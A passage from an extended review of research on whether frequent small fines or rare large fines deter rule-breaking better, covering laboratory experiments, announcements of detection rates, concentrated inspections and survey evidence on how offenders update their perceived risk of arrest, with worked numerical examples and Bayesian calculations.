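In experiments that tell people the odds, severe punishment usually deters better than frequent punishment. Erev and Marx cite a study in which 83% of people preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The expected losses are equal, so a policymaker who relied on this result would conclude that very rare, very large fines deter best.

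Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, tested this by asking 139 students in Queensland to decide thirty times whether to comply with a regulation. Each time, she told them the cost of complying, the probability of inspection and the fine. At the end, she drew one decision at random and paid the students according to it. The experiment was therefore close to a series of one-off choices.

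Her predictions came from Becker's model. A person with income *y* who complies at a cost of *c* gets the utility *U*(*y* − *c*). A person who violates gets

*p* × *U*(*y* − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*y*),

where *p* is the probability of paying the fine *F*. A small percentage increase in *p* deters more than the same percentage increase in *F* when

[*U*(*y*) − *U*(*y* − *F*)] / *F* > *U*′(*y* − *F*).

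The left side is the average utility lost per dollar of the fine, and the right side is the utility lost with the last dollar. A risk-averse person loses more utility with each additional dollar, so the right side is larger and raising the fine works better. The opposite is true for someone who likes risk.

In a separate set of lottery choices, 83% of the students were risk averse and only 4% liked risk. Larger fines should therefore deter them more than more likely inspections, and in sixteen of the thirty decisions they generally did. When Friesen raised the inspection probability and lowered the fine to match, compliance fell significantly in six of ten comparisons. On average over these decisions, each extra percentage point of inspection probability reduced the chance of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point.

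In all sixteen decisions, however, complying cost more than the expected fine, so violating was profitable on average. In ten others, the expected fine was larger than the cost of complying, as in the running example. Friesen found no clear advantage for either approach in those ten. Four of six comparisons showed no significant change, one favoured frequent inspection and one favoured large fines. Her results therefore support large fines mainly where a risk-neutral person would break the rule anyway.

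Friesen also reviews earlier experiments, whose results varied. In Block and Gerety's 1995 experiment on price-fixing, students responded more to larger fines, while prisoners responded more to a higher probability of detection. Block and Gerety suspected that prisoners like risk more, but the two groups did not differ in their answers to hypothetical questions about risk. Anderson and Stafford (2003) punished people who failed to contribute to a shared fund and found that the size of the punishment mattered more than its probability. Murphy and Stranlund (2007) found that compliance did not change between a low and a high probability of detection when the expected penalty was the same.

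Learning from experience is not the only possible reason for the difference between Friesen's result and Teodorescu and colleagues'. Only one of the decisions Friesen's students made would count, so a large fine could take much of their earnings. Over many paid rounds, good and bad luck partly even out, so a risk-averse person has less reason to fear a large fine in any one round. The 2004 gambles remain a cleaner comparison because readers and samplers faced the same payoffs. In those gambles, only the Technion samplers complied more under the equivalent of frequent small fines.

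### Could something else explain the advantage of frequent fines?

Risk aversion predicts the opposite of what Teodorescu and colleagues found, because a rare large fine deters a risk-averse person more than a frequent small one does. Their result could come from a liking for risk or from diminishing sensitivity to losses. With diminishing sensitivity, a fine ten times as large feels less than ten times as bad, so it doesn't make up for catching a tenth as many people.

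The effect's disappearance at moderate inspection rates is consistent with diminishing sensitivity, which would also matter less at those rates. Lowering the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the matched fine by ten, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 only doubles it.

*On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that makes risk attitudes a less likely explanation. Groups of four online workers chose between a responsible and a reckless option for 60 rounds, with full feedback and a complete description of the payoffs. The reckless option paid 1 98% of the time and lost 60 the other 2%. The responsible option paid 0, but in the basic version anyone who chose it had a 2% risk of losing 60 if somebody else in the group was reckless. A second version protected responsible players from this risk, as an app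 that warned of reckless people nearby might do.

In a third version, every reckless choice also incurred a penalty of 1.2. This made the reckless option worse on average and almost always worse than the responsible one, so the penalty's success could have had more than one cause. Roth and colleagues therefore added a version in which reckless players paid the 1.2 only 95% of the time and gained 24 the other 5%. The gain made recklessness slightly more profitable on average than it had been with no penalty.

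| Version | Average payoff from being reckless | Responsible choices |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −0.22 | 9% |
| No penalty, responsible players protected | −0.22 | 9% |
| Penalty of 1.2 every time | −1.42 | 85% |
| Penalty of 1.2 on 95% of occasions, gain of 24 on the rest | −0.16 | 60% |

The share of reckless choices fell from 91% to 40% in the last version, even though that version raised the average payoff from being reckless and made it more variable, which should have led people who like risk to be reckless more often. A strong dislike of losses could explain that fall but not the choices in the protected version, where it should have led people to take the sure 0 and only 9% of choices did so. The penalty changed which option did better on most occasions. A model with five memories predicted 78% responsible choices in the last version, and the sampling and weighting model predicted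 55%.

The experiment gives violators a bonus when inspectors miss them, which seldom happens in real enforcement. Roth and colleagues suggest the example of a tradesperson who cuts corners to serve more customers and earns more when competitors hold back. They designed the last version after seeing the other results. Because participants could read the odds, the experiment shows the effect of frequent penalties but doesn't isolate the effect of learning from outcomes.

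Limited liability is harder to dismiss. If people cannot lose more than they have earned, a large fine may cost them less than its stated amount. Suppose a participant in the running example has earned 20 and faces a 1% risk of a fine of 110. If the experimenter can collect only the 20, the expected penalty is 0.2, not 1.1, and violating pays. The shortfall would be greatest for the rarest inspections, which carry the largest fines, and would vanish at moderate inspection rates. Teodorescu and colleagues found the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to show that participants neglected the rare fine. The same problem arises outside the laboratory, since Polinsky's double parker might not be able to pay $10,000.

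Frequent fines could also carry a moral message, as reminders that what people are doing is wrong and that someone cares about it. This could well have contributed in a task about honest reporting. But it cannot explain why the Technion samplers risked a rare large loss more often than a frequent small one, because they were choosing between unmarked buttons.

Finally, people who are fined often learn sooner what the enforcer punishes and how heavily. Announcing the fine removed part of this advantage, but it could also have increased cheating. Participants who heard that the fine was large might have guessed that checks were rare, since an enforcer can save money by combining large fines with few checks.

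*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people make this inference. In its experiment with 675 people, one member of each group of three could take money intended for a charity. That person saw the size of the sanction but not the probability of detection, and earned a bonus for guessing the probability correctly. The average guess hardly changed with the size of the sanction. Except when a computer set the sanction at random, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities to go with higher sanctions, so the guesses should have risen too. However, the available probabilities ranged from 0.25 to 0.85, so participants had no reason to suspect that a large sanction was making up for very rare inspections.

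### Concentrating inspections

A city that cannot afford more inspections could still inspect a few places often by concentrating its inspections there. In *Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior*, Hernández, Neeman and Zultan (2023) examined when this reduces the total number of violations. They compared a uniform detection probability with a mixture of high and low probabilities that has the same average. The mixture can reduce violations only if people can tell which probability applies where they are.

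Let π(*p*) be the share of people who violate when the detection probability is *p*. If a fraction λ of situations have the low probability *p*<sub>L</sub> and the rest have the high probability *p*<sub>H</sub>, concentration helps when

λπ(*p*<sub>L</sub>) + (1 − λ)π(*p*<sub>H</sub>) < π(*p*).

Hernández and colleagues assume that as detection rises from zero, violations fall slowly at first, then steeply, and slowly again once few violators remain. When detection is low, a little enforcement everywhere prevents almost no violations, so it is better to give up on some places and enforce the rule properly in others. Once uniform enforcement already deters most people, moving inspectors from one place to another adds more violations in the first place than it prevents in the second. A stronger temptation to violate lengthens the first part of the curve, which strengthens the case for concentrating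 enforcement.

The researchers tested this with 250 participants in Valencia, who chose for 200 rounds between a safe payoff of 5 and a risky option and learned the odds from experience. For 100 rounds, participants saw a yellow circle and the probability of a sanction was 0.6. For the other 100, the circle was red on 56% of rounds and blue on the rest. A sanction was certain when the circle was red and had a probability of one in twelve when it was blue, so the average risk was almost the same in both halves. Five groups of 50 faced different rewards and losses. The violation rates below are calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients.

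| Reward if not sanctioned | Loss if sanctioned | Average payoff from violating at 0.6 | Violations, uniform risk | Violations, concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | −26 | 12% | 20% |
| 10 | 30 | −14 | 14% | 26% |
| 30 | 30 | −6 | 33% | 33% |
| 30 | 10 | 6 | 45% | 39% |
| 50 | 10 | 14 | 59% | 43% |

Concentrating enforcement reduced violations only in the two groups where violating earned more on average under uniform enforcement than the safe option's payoff of 5, and the evidence in one of those groups was weak (p = 0.072). It increased violations where uniform enforcement already deterred nearly everyone. The 2010 experiment with groups of four fits this pattern, because violating was also profitable under its uniform policy, and concentrating punishment on the earliest violations sharply reduced the number of violations.

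The uniform risk of 0.6 was far from rare, so the results provide little direct evidence about a city that catches one violation in ten. For such a city, the five-memory model suggests that the size of the fine determines whether it is better to spread inspectors evenly or concentrate them. If ten equally busy streets have enough inspectors to catch 10% of violations overall, and drivers do not change streets, spreading the inspectors evenly gives a violation rate of 59% with the usual loss of 10. Putting them all on one street, where they catch everyone, stops violations there but leaves the other nine streets without enforcement, for an overall rate of 90%. If the loss were only 0.5, a driver would need to recall at least four catches in five to be deterred. Spreading the inspectors evenly would then deter almost nobody, while putting them all on one street would still reduce violations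 to 90%.

One of Hernández and colleagues' results does not fit the pattern of underweighting. In the group that stood to gain 10 or lose 50, the risky option on blue rounds was worth 5 on average, the same as the safe option. Someone who decided by recalling five blue rounds would recall no sanction, and so violate, 65% of the time. But even if every violation in the concentrated half happened on a blue round, participants, who had learned about the rare loss from experience, violated on only about 45% of those rounds.

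## 2016 to 2025: what happens when the detection rate is announced

People tend to overweight a small probability when they read it, so publishing the detection rate might correct the underweighting. Announcing the size of the fine is not enough, because Teodorescu and colleagues' participants still cheated more under rare large fines when they knew the size.

Publishing the rate can fail for three reasons. People may not believe the figure. They may believe it about others but think they are harder to catch. Or they may accept that it applies to them and still act on their memory of violations that went unpunished. A more trusted source could persuade people who doubt the figure, and a figure for a particular street or type of tax return could persuade those who think they are harder to catch. Neither would do much to change the behavior of people who already accept that the figure applies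 to them.

### Known odds, then feedback

Erev describes a 2017 experiment in which participants had little reason to doubt the odds or think themselves exempt from them. After reading the odds, they chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. They got no feedback in the first five rounds and full feedback after that.

Before the feedback started, participants chose the sure loss 51% of the time and the risk 49% of the time. After five rounds with feedback, they took the risk 65% of the time, even though they already knew the odds. This rise of 16 percentage points is a clearer result than the reversal Erev describes, from an initial preference for the sure loss, because 51% is close to an even split.

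Everyone in this experiment must have known about the rare loss. The chance of seeing no loss in five rounds is 77%, so most people had just seen five rounds in a row without one. The experimenters paid each participant for one randomly chosen round, so good and bad luck would not even out over the 25 rounds. Some participants may have thought they could predict when the loss was due, as many of Szollosi and colleagues' participants did. The two options had the same expected value, so the result does not show how large a penalty would stop people from switching.

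Other experiments found similar results. Roth and colleagues' participants mostly made the reckless choice when it carried no extra penalty, even though they could read the odds. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) cites several studies in which people who had both a description of every option and experience of its outcomes relied mainly on the experience.

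A simple calculation shows how a few memories can outweigh a figure that someone believes. Suppose a person in the running example bases a share *s* of their valuation on the announced odds and the rest on a few remembered violations, none of which led to a catch. The announced odds make violating worth −0.1, and the memories make it worth 1. Violating looks attractive when

*s* × (−0.1) + (1 − *s*) × 1 > 0,

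that is, when *s* is below 0.91. The next table keeps the detection probability at 0.1 and varies the loss.

| Loss when caught | Value of violating at the announced odds | Weight the announcement needs in order to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 | 91% |
| 20 | −1.1 | 48% |
| 50 | −4.1 | 20% |
| 100 | −9.1 | 10% |

An announcement has to outweigh almost everything a person remembers if violating is only slightly worse than complying, but it needs much less influence when the loss is large. This suggests that announcing the rate and raising the fine could work better together than either alone, because the announced odds give the fine some influence on people who have never been caught. The weight *s* is an assumption here and could well shrink as unpunished violations accumulate.

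### Telling people which action gets them punished

In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues let people learn about a punishment from experience and then told them what was causing it. Participants played an online game in which they clicked on two planets to trade. Each trade had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After two three-minute blocks, the researchers warned the players about pirates. In the next three blocks, trading with one planet sometimes attracted a pirate ship, which stole a share of the player's total points. Trading with the other attracted only harmless ships. Players would earn the most by avoiding the first planet, but nobody had told them which one it was.

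After the third of these blocks, a message on the screen named the planet that was attracting the pirates. Players had to answer questions about the message correctly before they could start a final block under the same rules.

The message said what caused the punishment but not how likely it was. It was like telling drivers that all their tickets come from one street, but not how often inspectors go there. The experiments therefore test whether people act on correct information about a danger, which is only part of what announcing a detection rate would have to achieve.

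In Experiment 1, each trade with the dangerous planet had a 20% chance of attracting a pirate ship, and an attack cost 20% of the player's points. A computer algorithm sorted the 167 psychology students into three groups, based on their choices in the last block before the message and the block after it:

- 34 "sensitive" students learned from experience to avoid the dangerous planet.
- 92 "unaware" students started avoiding it only after the message.
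- 41 "compulsive" students did not clearly avoid it even then.

The researchers use "compulsive" only to mean continuing despite punishment, whatever the reason. The message helped most of the 133 students who had not learned from experience, with 69% changing their behaviour after reading it. Delaying the ship's arrival by up to three seconds after the click made no clear difference, but an enforcer can't conclude much from such short delays about fines that arrive weeks later.

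In Experiment 2, the researchers varied the chance of attracting a ship and kept the loss from each attack at 20%. Students avoided the dangerous planet more when the chance was 40% than when it was 20% or 10%, and those with rarer attacks were more likely to persist after the message. But more frequent attacks also caused larger total losses, which gave students a better reason to avoid them.

Experiment 3 removed most of this difference by comparing two policies with the same expected loss, 4% of a player's points. One group of 41 students faced a 10% chance of losing 40% of their points, and another 53 students faced a 40% chance of losing 10%. The students who faced frequent small losses avoided the dangerous planet more, and those who faced rare large losses were more likely to keep trading with it after the message.

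The match was not exact, because only one ship could appear at a time. When ships came often, players made more of their clicks while a ship was already there and no other could appear, so the group with frequent small losses probably lost less per click on the dangerous planet. That should have made these students less careful, but they were more careful than the other group.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers excluded many participants for failing attention checks or for answering questions too quickly or slowly. Only 94 of the 215 people in Experiment 3 remained, and 404 of 775 across all three experiments. Excluding inattentive people makes it less likely that those who persisted hadn't read the message, but the remaining students may differ from those excluded in other ways.

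Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, repeated the matched comparison with 267 online participants from 24 countries. Again, people who faced rare severe losses avoided the dangerous planet less than those who faced frequent mild ones, and more of them persisted after the message. The next table shows how many people were in each group in the four experiments.

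| Experiment | Learned from experience | Changed after the message | Persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Experiment 1 | 34 (20%) | 92 (55%) | 41 (25%) |
| 2023, Experiment 2 | 37 (26%) | 60 (42%) | 46 (32%) |
| 2023, Experiment 3 | 33 (35%) | 39 (41%) | 22 (23%) |
| 2025 follow-up | 70 (26%) | 126 (47%) | 71 (27%) |

Six months later, 128 of the participants in the follow-up played the game again, and most fell into the same group as before. The researchers had reassigned the planets at random, so people could not rely on what they had learned about a particular planet. This suggests that there are lasting differences in how people respond to punishment and warnings. Questionnaires about impulsivity, habits and other traits did not reliably identify who would persist.

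### Why some people ignored the message

Some of those who persisted seem not to have accepted the message. They had answered the questions about it correctly, but after the final block they still tended to blame the harmless planet for attacks. A comprehension test can therefore overstate how well a warning has worked, because people can repeat a statement without believing it.

Disbelief does not explain every case. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues found that many of the people who persisted did change their beliefs about what caused the attacks and their opinion of the two planets, but kept trading with the dangerous one. They disliked losing points as much as everyone else did.

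After each block, Zeng and colleagues asked participants how they had divided their clicks and which division would have earned the most points. People who persisted described their own behaviour accurately and thought it was close to the best strategy, so they were not acting out of habit either. What they had learned about the danger had not changed their view of what to do.

Their earlier gains or losses may have contributed to this. Among the students in the 2023 experiments who faced a 20% chance of attack and did not learn from experience, those who persisted after the message had gained an average of 272 points in the block before it, while those who changed their behaviour had lost an average of 315. A player who is still gaining points could conclude that trading is worthwhile despite the attacks. But this difference accounted for only about 5% of the variation in who persisted,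 so other factors must explain most of it.

A player could also accept the message that one planet attracted all the pirates and still reasonably misjudge attacks as too rare to matter. The message did not give the probability of an attack or the average loss, which might have changed that player's mind. The experiments therefore cannot show how many people would have persisted if they had also been told that the dangerous planet was not worth the risk.

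### A published rate against a clean record

Sometimes people know the published detection rate for one option and have experience of another. A driver who has parked illegally on one street for months without getting a ticket may consider parking on a second street, where a sign gives the detection rate. Tiede and colleagues studied this kind of choice using gambles, first with 219 students in Germany and then with 248 online participants in the United States. One group read descriptions of both options, another sampled both, and a third read about one and sampled the other.

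The third group treated described and sampled information alike. In the first experiment, their choices were consistent with overweighting the rarest outcome 51% of the time when they had read about it and 53% of the time when it belonged to the option they sampled. In the second experiment, both figures were 53%. People showed no general preference for the described or the sampled option. When the researchers fitted prospect theory to the choices, a single set of decision weights described both options better than separate sets did. The researchers suggest that people convert the two kinds of information into a common form to compare them.

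If drivers do the same, they will take both a published rate and their own clean record at face value. Suppose the true risk on both streets is 5%. After 20 violations on the familiar street, 36% of drivers will never have had a ticket there. They will see a choice between a 5% risk and no risk, so a truthful sign on the other street may send them back to the familiar one.

But these experiments are weak evidence about rare detection. About 90% of the problems offered two risky options, which usually produce a small gap or a reversed one. People who sampled both options did not underweight rare outcomes compared with people who read about both, so the mixed format had no ordinary gap to remove. Participants also sampled a lot, with a median of 19 draws from the sampled option in the first experiment. In the researchers' simulations, the gap in mixed choices was 1.5 percentage points after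 20 draws from the sampled option and 4.9 points after five. A driver who has committed only a few violations is closer to the five-draw case.

More often, the published rate and the personal record concern the same violation. A published rate is usually an average, and some people are harder to catch than others, so people have a reason to consult their own record. Someone who believed that everyone faced exactly the published risk would have no such reason, just as ten heads in a row don't change the odds on the next toss of a fair coin.

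Suppose that half of all drivers have a 2% risk per violation because they park on quiet streets, while the other half have an 18% risk. Nobody knows which half they belong to, and the city truthfully publishes the average of 10%. By Bayes' rule, a driver who has committed ten violations without being caught has a probability of

0.98¹⁰ / (0.98¹⁰ + 0.82¹⁰) = 0.86

of being in the low-risk half. This driver's risk on the next violation is 0.86 × 2% + 0.14 × 18%, or about 4.3%. That is below the 1/11 at which violating stops paying in the running example, so a risk-neutral driver would be right to continue. A person who thinks that the official figure does not apply to them is therefore not always fooling themselves. The city could publish a separate rate for each street, but that would also tell drivers where they can park illegally at little risk.

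### When the true rate is lower than people think

Announcing the rate could also backfire if people believe it. Pickett, Loughran and Bushway (2016), in *Consequences of legal risk communication for sanction perception updating and white-collar criminality*, surveyed 878 adults in the United States. They gave 309 of them, chosen at random, FBI figures on the share of cases that lead to an arrest: 26% for fraud, 33% for embezzlement, 26% for forgery, 21% for theft and 13% for burglary.

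Everyone then read three scenarios in which a friend offered them a chance to commit a crime. In one, they could invest $5,000 using inside information. In another, an accountant could halve their taxes if they gave false information. In the last, a friend who repaired cars could overcharge an insurer by $2,000 and split the money with them. For each scenario, participants estimated how likely they were to be caught and how likely they were to accept the offer. The table compares the two groups.

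| Crime | Average perceived risk, no figures | Average perceived risk, after the figures | Some chance of offending, no figures | Some chance of offending, after the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | 51% | 41% | 38% | 37% |
| Tax fraud | 62% | 56% | 24% | 29% |
| Insurance fraud | 47% | 40% | 30% | 35% |

The figures lowered the perceived risk of all three crimes. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and past offending, the reductions ranged from 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the crime and on whether the figures had surprised the participant. The figures did not affect participants' estimates of the chance that unemployment would rise, so participants were not simply giving lower numbers to every later question. Yim, Choi and Vieraitis (2024), in *Testing the Effects of Deterrence Communications on Illegal Marijuana Dealing*, note that other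 recent experiments have also changed people's perceptions of punishment by giving them information about it.

The effect on willingness to offend is less certain. None of the differences in the last two columns was statistically significant. Pickett and colleagues did estimate a small indirect increase, based on the drop in perceived risk and the tendency of people who perceived less risk to be more willing to offend. But perceived risk was not randomly assigned within each group. People who were already inclined to cheat may have played down the risk to justify themselves, which would make the indirect effect look larger than it is. The survey gives no sign that publishing the true rate deterred anyone, and some reason to fear that it could make people more willing to offend.

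People also changed their estimates by less than the FBI figures might seem to warrant. Those who had read that 26% of fraud cases lead to an arrest still put their own chance of being caught for tax fraud at 56%. Some may have doubted the figure, but others could reasonably have thought that a figure for fraud in general did not apply to tax fraud. The figure also left out crimes the police never heard about, so the risk per offence was probably even lower than 26%.

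Participants in the survey had not learned the risk of arrest by committing these crimes, so the results mainly concern people who have yet to start. Overestimating the risk may deter such people, and announcing the true rate would weaken that deterrent. Pickett and colleagues conclude that publishing arrest rates is more likely to deter people who underestimate the risk. Their survey could not test this, because participants on average overestimated the risk for all three crimes.

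### Announcing where the inspectors are

An enforcer can also publish the total amount of enforcement and keep its location secret. Calford and DeAngelo (2022) examined this choice in *Ambiguity and enforcement*, using a game between an officer and a driver. The officer divides monitoring between two roads and decides whether to reveal how much each road gets. The driver always knows the total and then chooses whether to speed on one of the roads or obey the limit.

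In one version, obeying gives the driver a 0.5 chance of winning 100 points. Speeding on a road gives a chance of 0.9 minus the monitoring on that road, so speeding is the better choice only where monitoring is below 0.4. An officer who reveals how monitoring is split between the two roads needs 0.4 on each road, or 0.8 in total, to make speeding no better than obeying.

If the officer hides how the detection probability is split between the two roads, the result depends on how drivers feel about unknown odds. When the two probabilities total 0.8, a driver who is indifferent to unknown odds expects 0.4 on each road and has no reason to prefer speeding. A driver who dislikes unknown odds will obey at a lower total, while one who likes them will speed even at a somewhat higher total. An officer who wants to prevent speeding should therefore hide the split from drivers who dislike unknown odds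 and reveal it to those who like them. An officer who wants revenue from fines should do the reverse.

The experiment presented officers and drivers as supervisors and workers so that participants' feelings about breaking the law would not affect their choices. Drivers acted as if they disliked uncertainty when total monitoring was high and liked it when total monitoring was low. Given this behavior, officers would have done best by always revealing how monitoring was split, but they revealed it about 70% of the time.

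Calford and DeAngelo also explain why hiding the total might not work. Suppose there is only one road, and the officer wants to prevent speeding at the lowest cost. An officer with enough monitoring to deter drivers would gain by announcing it, so drivers can take silence as a sign that monitoring is low. Real drivers may not make this inference, since Friehe and colleagues' participants inferred almost nothing about detection from the size of the sanction.

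Research on perceived arrest risk conflicts with the idea that people like uncertainty when enforcement is low. Pickett and colleagues cite a 2011 study of young felons by Loughran and others, in which uncertainty about the risk of arrest deterred some crimes, such as theft, when the offenders thought the risk was low. In Pickett and colleagues' own survey, people who were less sure of their estimates were more willing to commit tax fraud, but uncertainty made no clear difference for the other two crimes. Loughran and his colleagues inferred uncertainty from how much a person's estimates varied across similar crimes, while Pickett and colleagues asked people how sure they were.

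A monitoring level of 0.4 is far above the rate in a city that catches one speeder in a hundred, so these results don't show whether such a city should keep its patrols secret. Calford and DeAngelo cite an argument by the economist Edward Lazear that applies more directly. He reasoned that when police are scarce, announcing where they are will at least stop speeding on those roads, whereas drivers who know only that police are scarce may speed everywhere. When police are plentiful or the fine is large compared with the benefit of speeding, secrecy can make people obey the limit on every road. Lazear's argument assumes that drivers respond to the risk they have been told about. If they learn from experience instead, a large fine may not be enough to make secrecy work.

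## 2013 to 2026: evidence from crime, regulation and public health

Researchers set the detection probability in the laboratory and see every outcome and choice, but outside it they have to piece these together from arrest figures, inspection records and surveys. To show that someone underweights the risk of punishment, and why, they would need to know the true detection rate, the outcomes of that person's own violations, the person's estimate of the risk, and the person's choices.

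Comparing each of these with the next would distinguish Fox and Hadar's three causes: people may have seen an unrepresentative record, misestimated the risk from it, or given the risk too little weight when choosing.

In the running example, violating has a positive expected value if the risk of being caught is below 1/11. Violating is therefore consistent with an estimated risk of 5%, but a violator who estimates the risk at 15% seems to underweight it. That second conclusion depends on how much the violation is worth to that person. If getting away with it is worth 3 instead of 1, violating at a 15% risk has a positive expected value (0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 10 = 1.05).

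Most data lack at least one of the four:

| Source of data | True detection rate | Person's record | Person's estimate | Person's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest statistics | Reported crimes only | No | No | Reported crimes only |
| Inspection records | Sometimes | Inspections and fines | No | Only what inspectors find |
| Surveys that follow the same people | No | As people report it | Yes | As people report them |
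| Laboratory experiments | Yes | Yes | If researchers ask | Yes |

The true risk of being caught is the hardest quantity to measure because undetected violations usually leave no trace. Regulators know how many inspections they carried out, but Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart (2022), in *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime*, warn against treating that number as the risk. If every firm has a 10% chance of an inspection each year, about 35% of firms will go ten years without one and 7% will have three or more. A researcher who compared these two groups might conclude that the second faced stricter enforcement, even though both had the same chance of inspection.

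Barnum, Pogarsky and Nagin (2021) write in *Sanction risk perceptions, coherence, and deterrence* that research consistently finds that objective conditions related to the risk of arrest affect crime, but that researchers have assumed, without testing, that perceptions produce this effect. *Arrested Development* criticises prominent reviews for dismissing findings like Kleck's, which show no link between actual and perceived risk. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* also found that people did not correctly rank punishments by how likely, severe or quick they were, even after a correction for measurement error. However, Apel concludes in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* that people are sensitive to changes in enforcement, especially for behavior that is relevant to them.

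### Avoiding arrest lowers people's estimates

People who offend and avoid arrest tend to lower their estimates of the risk. Miceli and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lochner that found this, and also found that people raised their estimates after an arrest. They responded mainly to their own experience and very little to outside information. In *Differential updating and morality*, Kaiser followed German adolescents and compared each one's estimates over time. When the police detected a larger share of their offences, adolescents with weak morals raised their estimates more than those with strong morals did.

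These studies show that people learn from their own outcomes, but someone whose estimate falls may be correcting an overestimate rather than underweighting the risk. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and someone starts out believing it is 30%, with as much confidence as if they had already seen three catches in ten violations. If they then see ten more violations go unpunished, they have seen three catches in twenty, so their estimate falls to 15%, which is still too high. Many people do seem to start with estimates that are too high, as participants in Pickett and colleagues' survey did.

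*Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating*, a 2026 study in *Criminology*, used two surveys that followed young people over several years. Those arrested recently showed a relatively large increase in their estimates of the risk of being caught, while those arrested longer ago showed a small change that was not statistically significant. Barron and Yechiam's students, by contrast, lowered their estimates after a loss, so the students' result may not hold for real arrests.

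The researchers interpret the decline as a return to earlier beliefs over time. Forgetting could produce this pattern, but so could learning by someone who remembers and counts every violation. Suppose someone believes the risk is 10%, as confidently as if they had seen one arrest in ten violations. If they are arrested for the next violation, their estimate rises to two in 11, or 18%. After ten more violations without an arrest, it falls to two in 21, or 9.5%. People arrested longer ago have had more time to commit unpunished violations, so a study would need a record of each person's violations since the arrest to separate forgetting from learning.

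### Other reasons to ignore a small risk

Surveys taken at a single point in time also can't show whether people came to see the risk as lower after breaking the rule or saw it that way all along. Suppose half the population believes the risk is 5%, the other half believes it is 20%, and nobody ever changes their mind. In the running example, only the first half will violate. Violators will then report a lower risk than everyone else, as if breaking the rule had lowered their estimate. Following the same people over time, as Kaiser did, removes this problem as long as the differences between people are stable.

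Violators may also be right that their own risk is low. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* gives the example of street prostitution, where regular participants may correctly see a much smaller threat of arrest than outsiders presume. They may have learned where the police go, or stayed in the trade because they were good at avoiding arrest. A researcher who compares their behavior with the average arrest rate would conclude that they underweight the risk, even if they weigh their own risk accurately.

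Delay is another possible reason. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) reviews evidence that making long prison sentences longer has little effect on crime, while some kinds of targeted policing do deter it. The report describes this as consistent with present bias, the tendency to respond more to immediate costs and benefits than to distant ones. Becker had explained a similar pattern by saying that offenders like risk, and underweighting could explain it too.

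Comparing policies with the same expected fine can help show whether deterrence is weak because fines are delayed or because people underweight the risk of being caught. Suppose a violator gains 1 now, pays any fine months later, and counts a delayed fine at 70% of its size. With a detection probability of 0.1 and a fine of 11, violating seems to be worth 1 − 0.1 × 11 × 0.7 = 0.23. With a probability of 0.5 and a fine of 2.2, it is also worth 0.23. Delay weakens both policies equally, so it cannot explain why frequent small fines deter better than rare large ones. In the field, however, a regulator who inspects more often may also punish sooner, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

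The field result that looks most like underweighting is that differences in the perceived risk of arrest were unrelated to offending when that risk was below about 30%. *Offender Decision-Making in Criminology* (Pogarsky, Roche and Pickett, 2018) describes studies that found this, including one by Loughran and others (2012) that followed serious adolescent offenders. Above that threshold, those who saw a higher risk offended less, and the relationship became stronger as the perceived risk rose.

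If a risk below 30% had no influence on these offenders, neither Becker's trade nor prospect theory would hold for them. But the studies did not randomly assign people's perceptions, so offenders who saw a low risk may have differed in other ways. The threshold is also a perceived risk, and the true rate may be much lower. It is therefore a different quantity from the detection probability of 0.3 in Erev and colleagues' simulations.

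Some small risks seem to have the opposite effect. The National Academies committee gives the example of a thief who is much less likely to steal a purse from a parked car if there is even a very small chance that the purse contains a phone the owner can track. The committee attributes this to the vividness of the risk, which the small-sample models don't account for.

Police crackdowns are also ambiguous evidence. Pogarsky and colleagues describe a 1990 review by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, who found that a crackdown's effect often fades while the crackdown is still going on, and that some of the effect outlasts it. Sherman thought people dislike uncertainty about the risk, and that this uncertainty is greatest when a crackdown has just begun or just ended. But the fading also resembles the behavior of Erev's participants, who read the odds and then took more risks once they began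 to see outcomes. Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs according to the laws of probability, could behave in the same way if they had expected a stricter crackdown.

### Frequent detection without a psychological bias

Frequent detection can help deter people even if they learn rationally and don't misjudge or underweight the risk of being caught, because it teaches more of them the penalty. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Playing without a rulebook*, studied enforcement when people discover the penalty only by committing the crime. Suppose drivers expect a trivial fine and will stop parking illegally once they find out how large it is. After 20 violations each, 88% of them will have found out if the detection probability is 0.1, but only 18% if it is 0.01. This advantage depends on people expecting too small a fine. If they expect too large a fine, frequent detection will teach them that they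 have less to fear.

Uncertainty about the probability of being caught can have a similar effect. Becker's argument for the highest possible fine assumes that people know this probability. *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension* (Bebchuk and Kaplow, 1992) shows that if people observe it imperfectly, it may be better to spend more on enforcement and impose lower sanctions.

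A small error in judging the risk could make a rare, large fine deter less than a common, small one with the same expected penalty. If detection has a probability of 0.01 and the fine is 110, a driver who underestimates the probability by half a percentage point sees an expected penalty of 0.55 instead of 1.1 and will commit the violation for a gain of 1. With a probability of 0.5 and a fine of 2.2, the same error lowers the expected penalty only from 1.1 to about 1.09, and the driver complies. However, people may make larger errors about common risks than about rare ones.

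Miceli and colleagues reach a less favorable conclusion about raising the detection probability. In their model, a person has two chances to commit a crime and does so whenever the gain is larger than the perceived probability of punishment multiplied by the sanction. A catch in the first period raises the perceived probability, and an undetected crime lowers it. If people start with beliefs that are correct on average and update them by Bayes' rule, the new estimates are

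after a catch: *p* + σ²/*p*

after an undetected crime: *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*),

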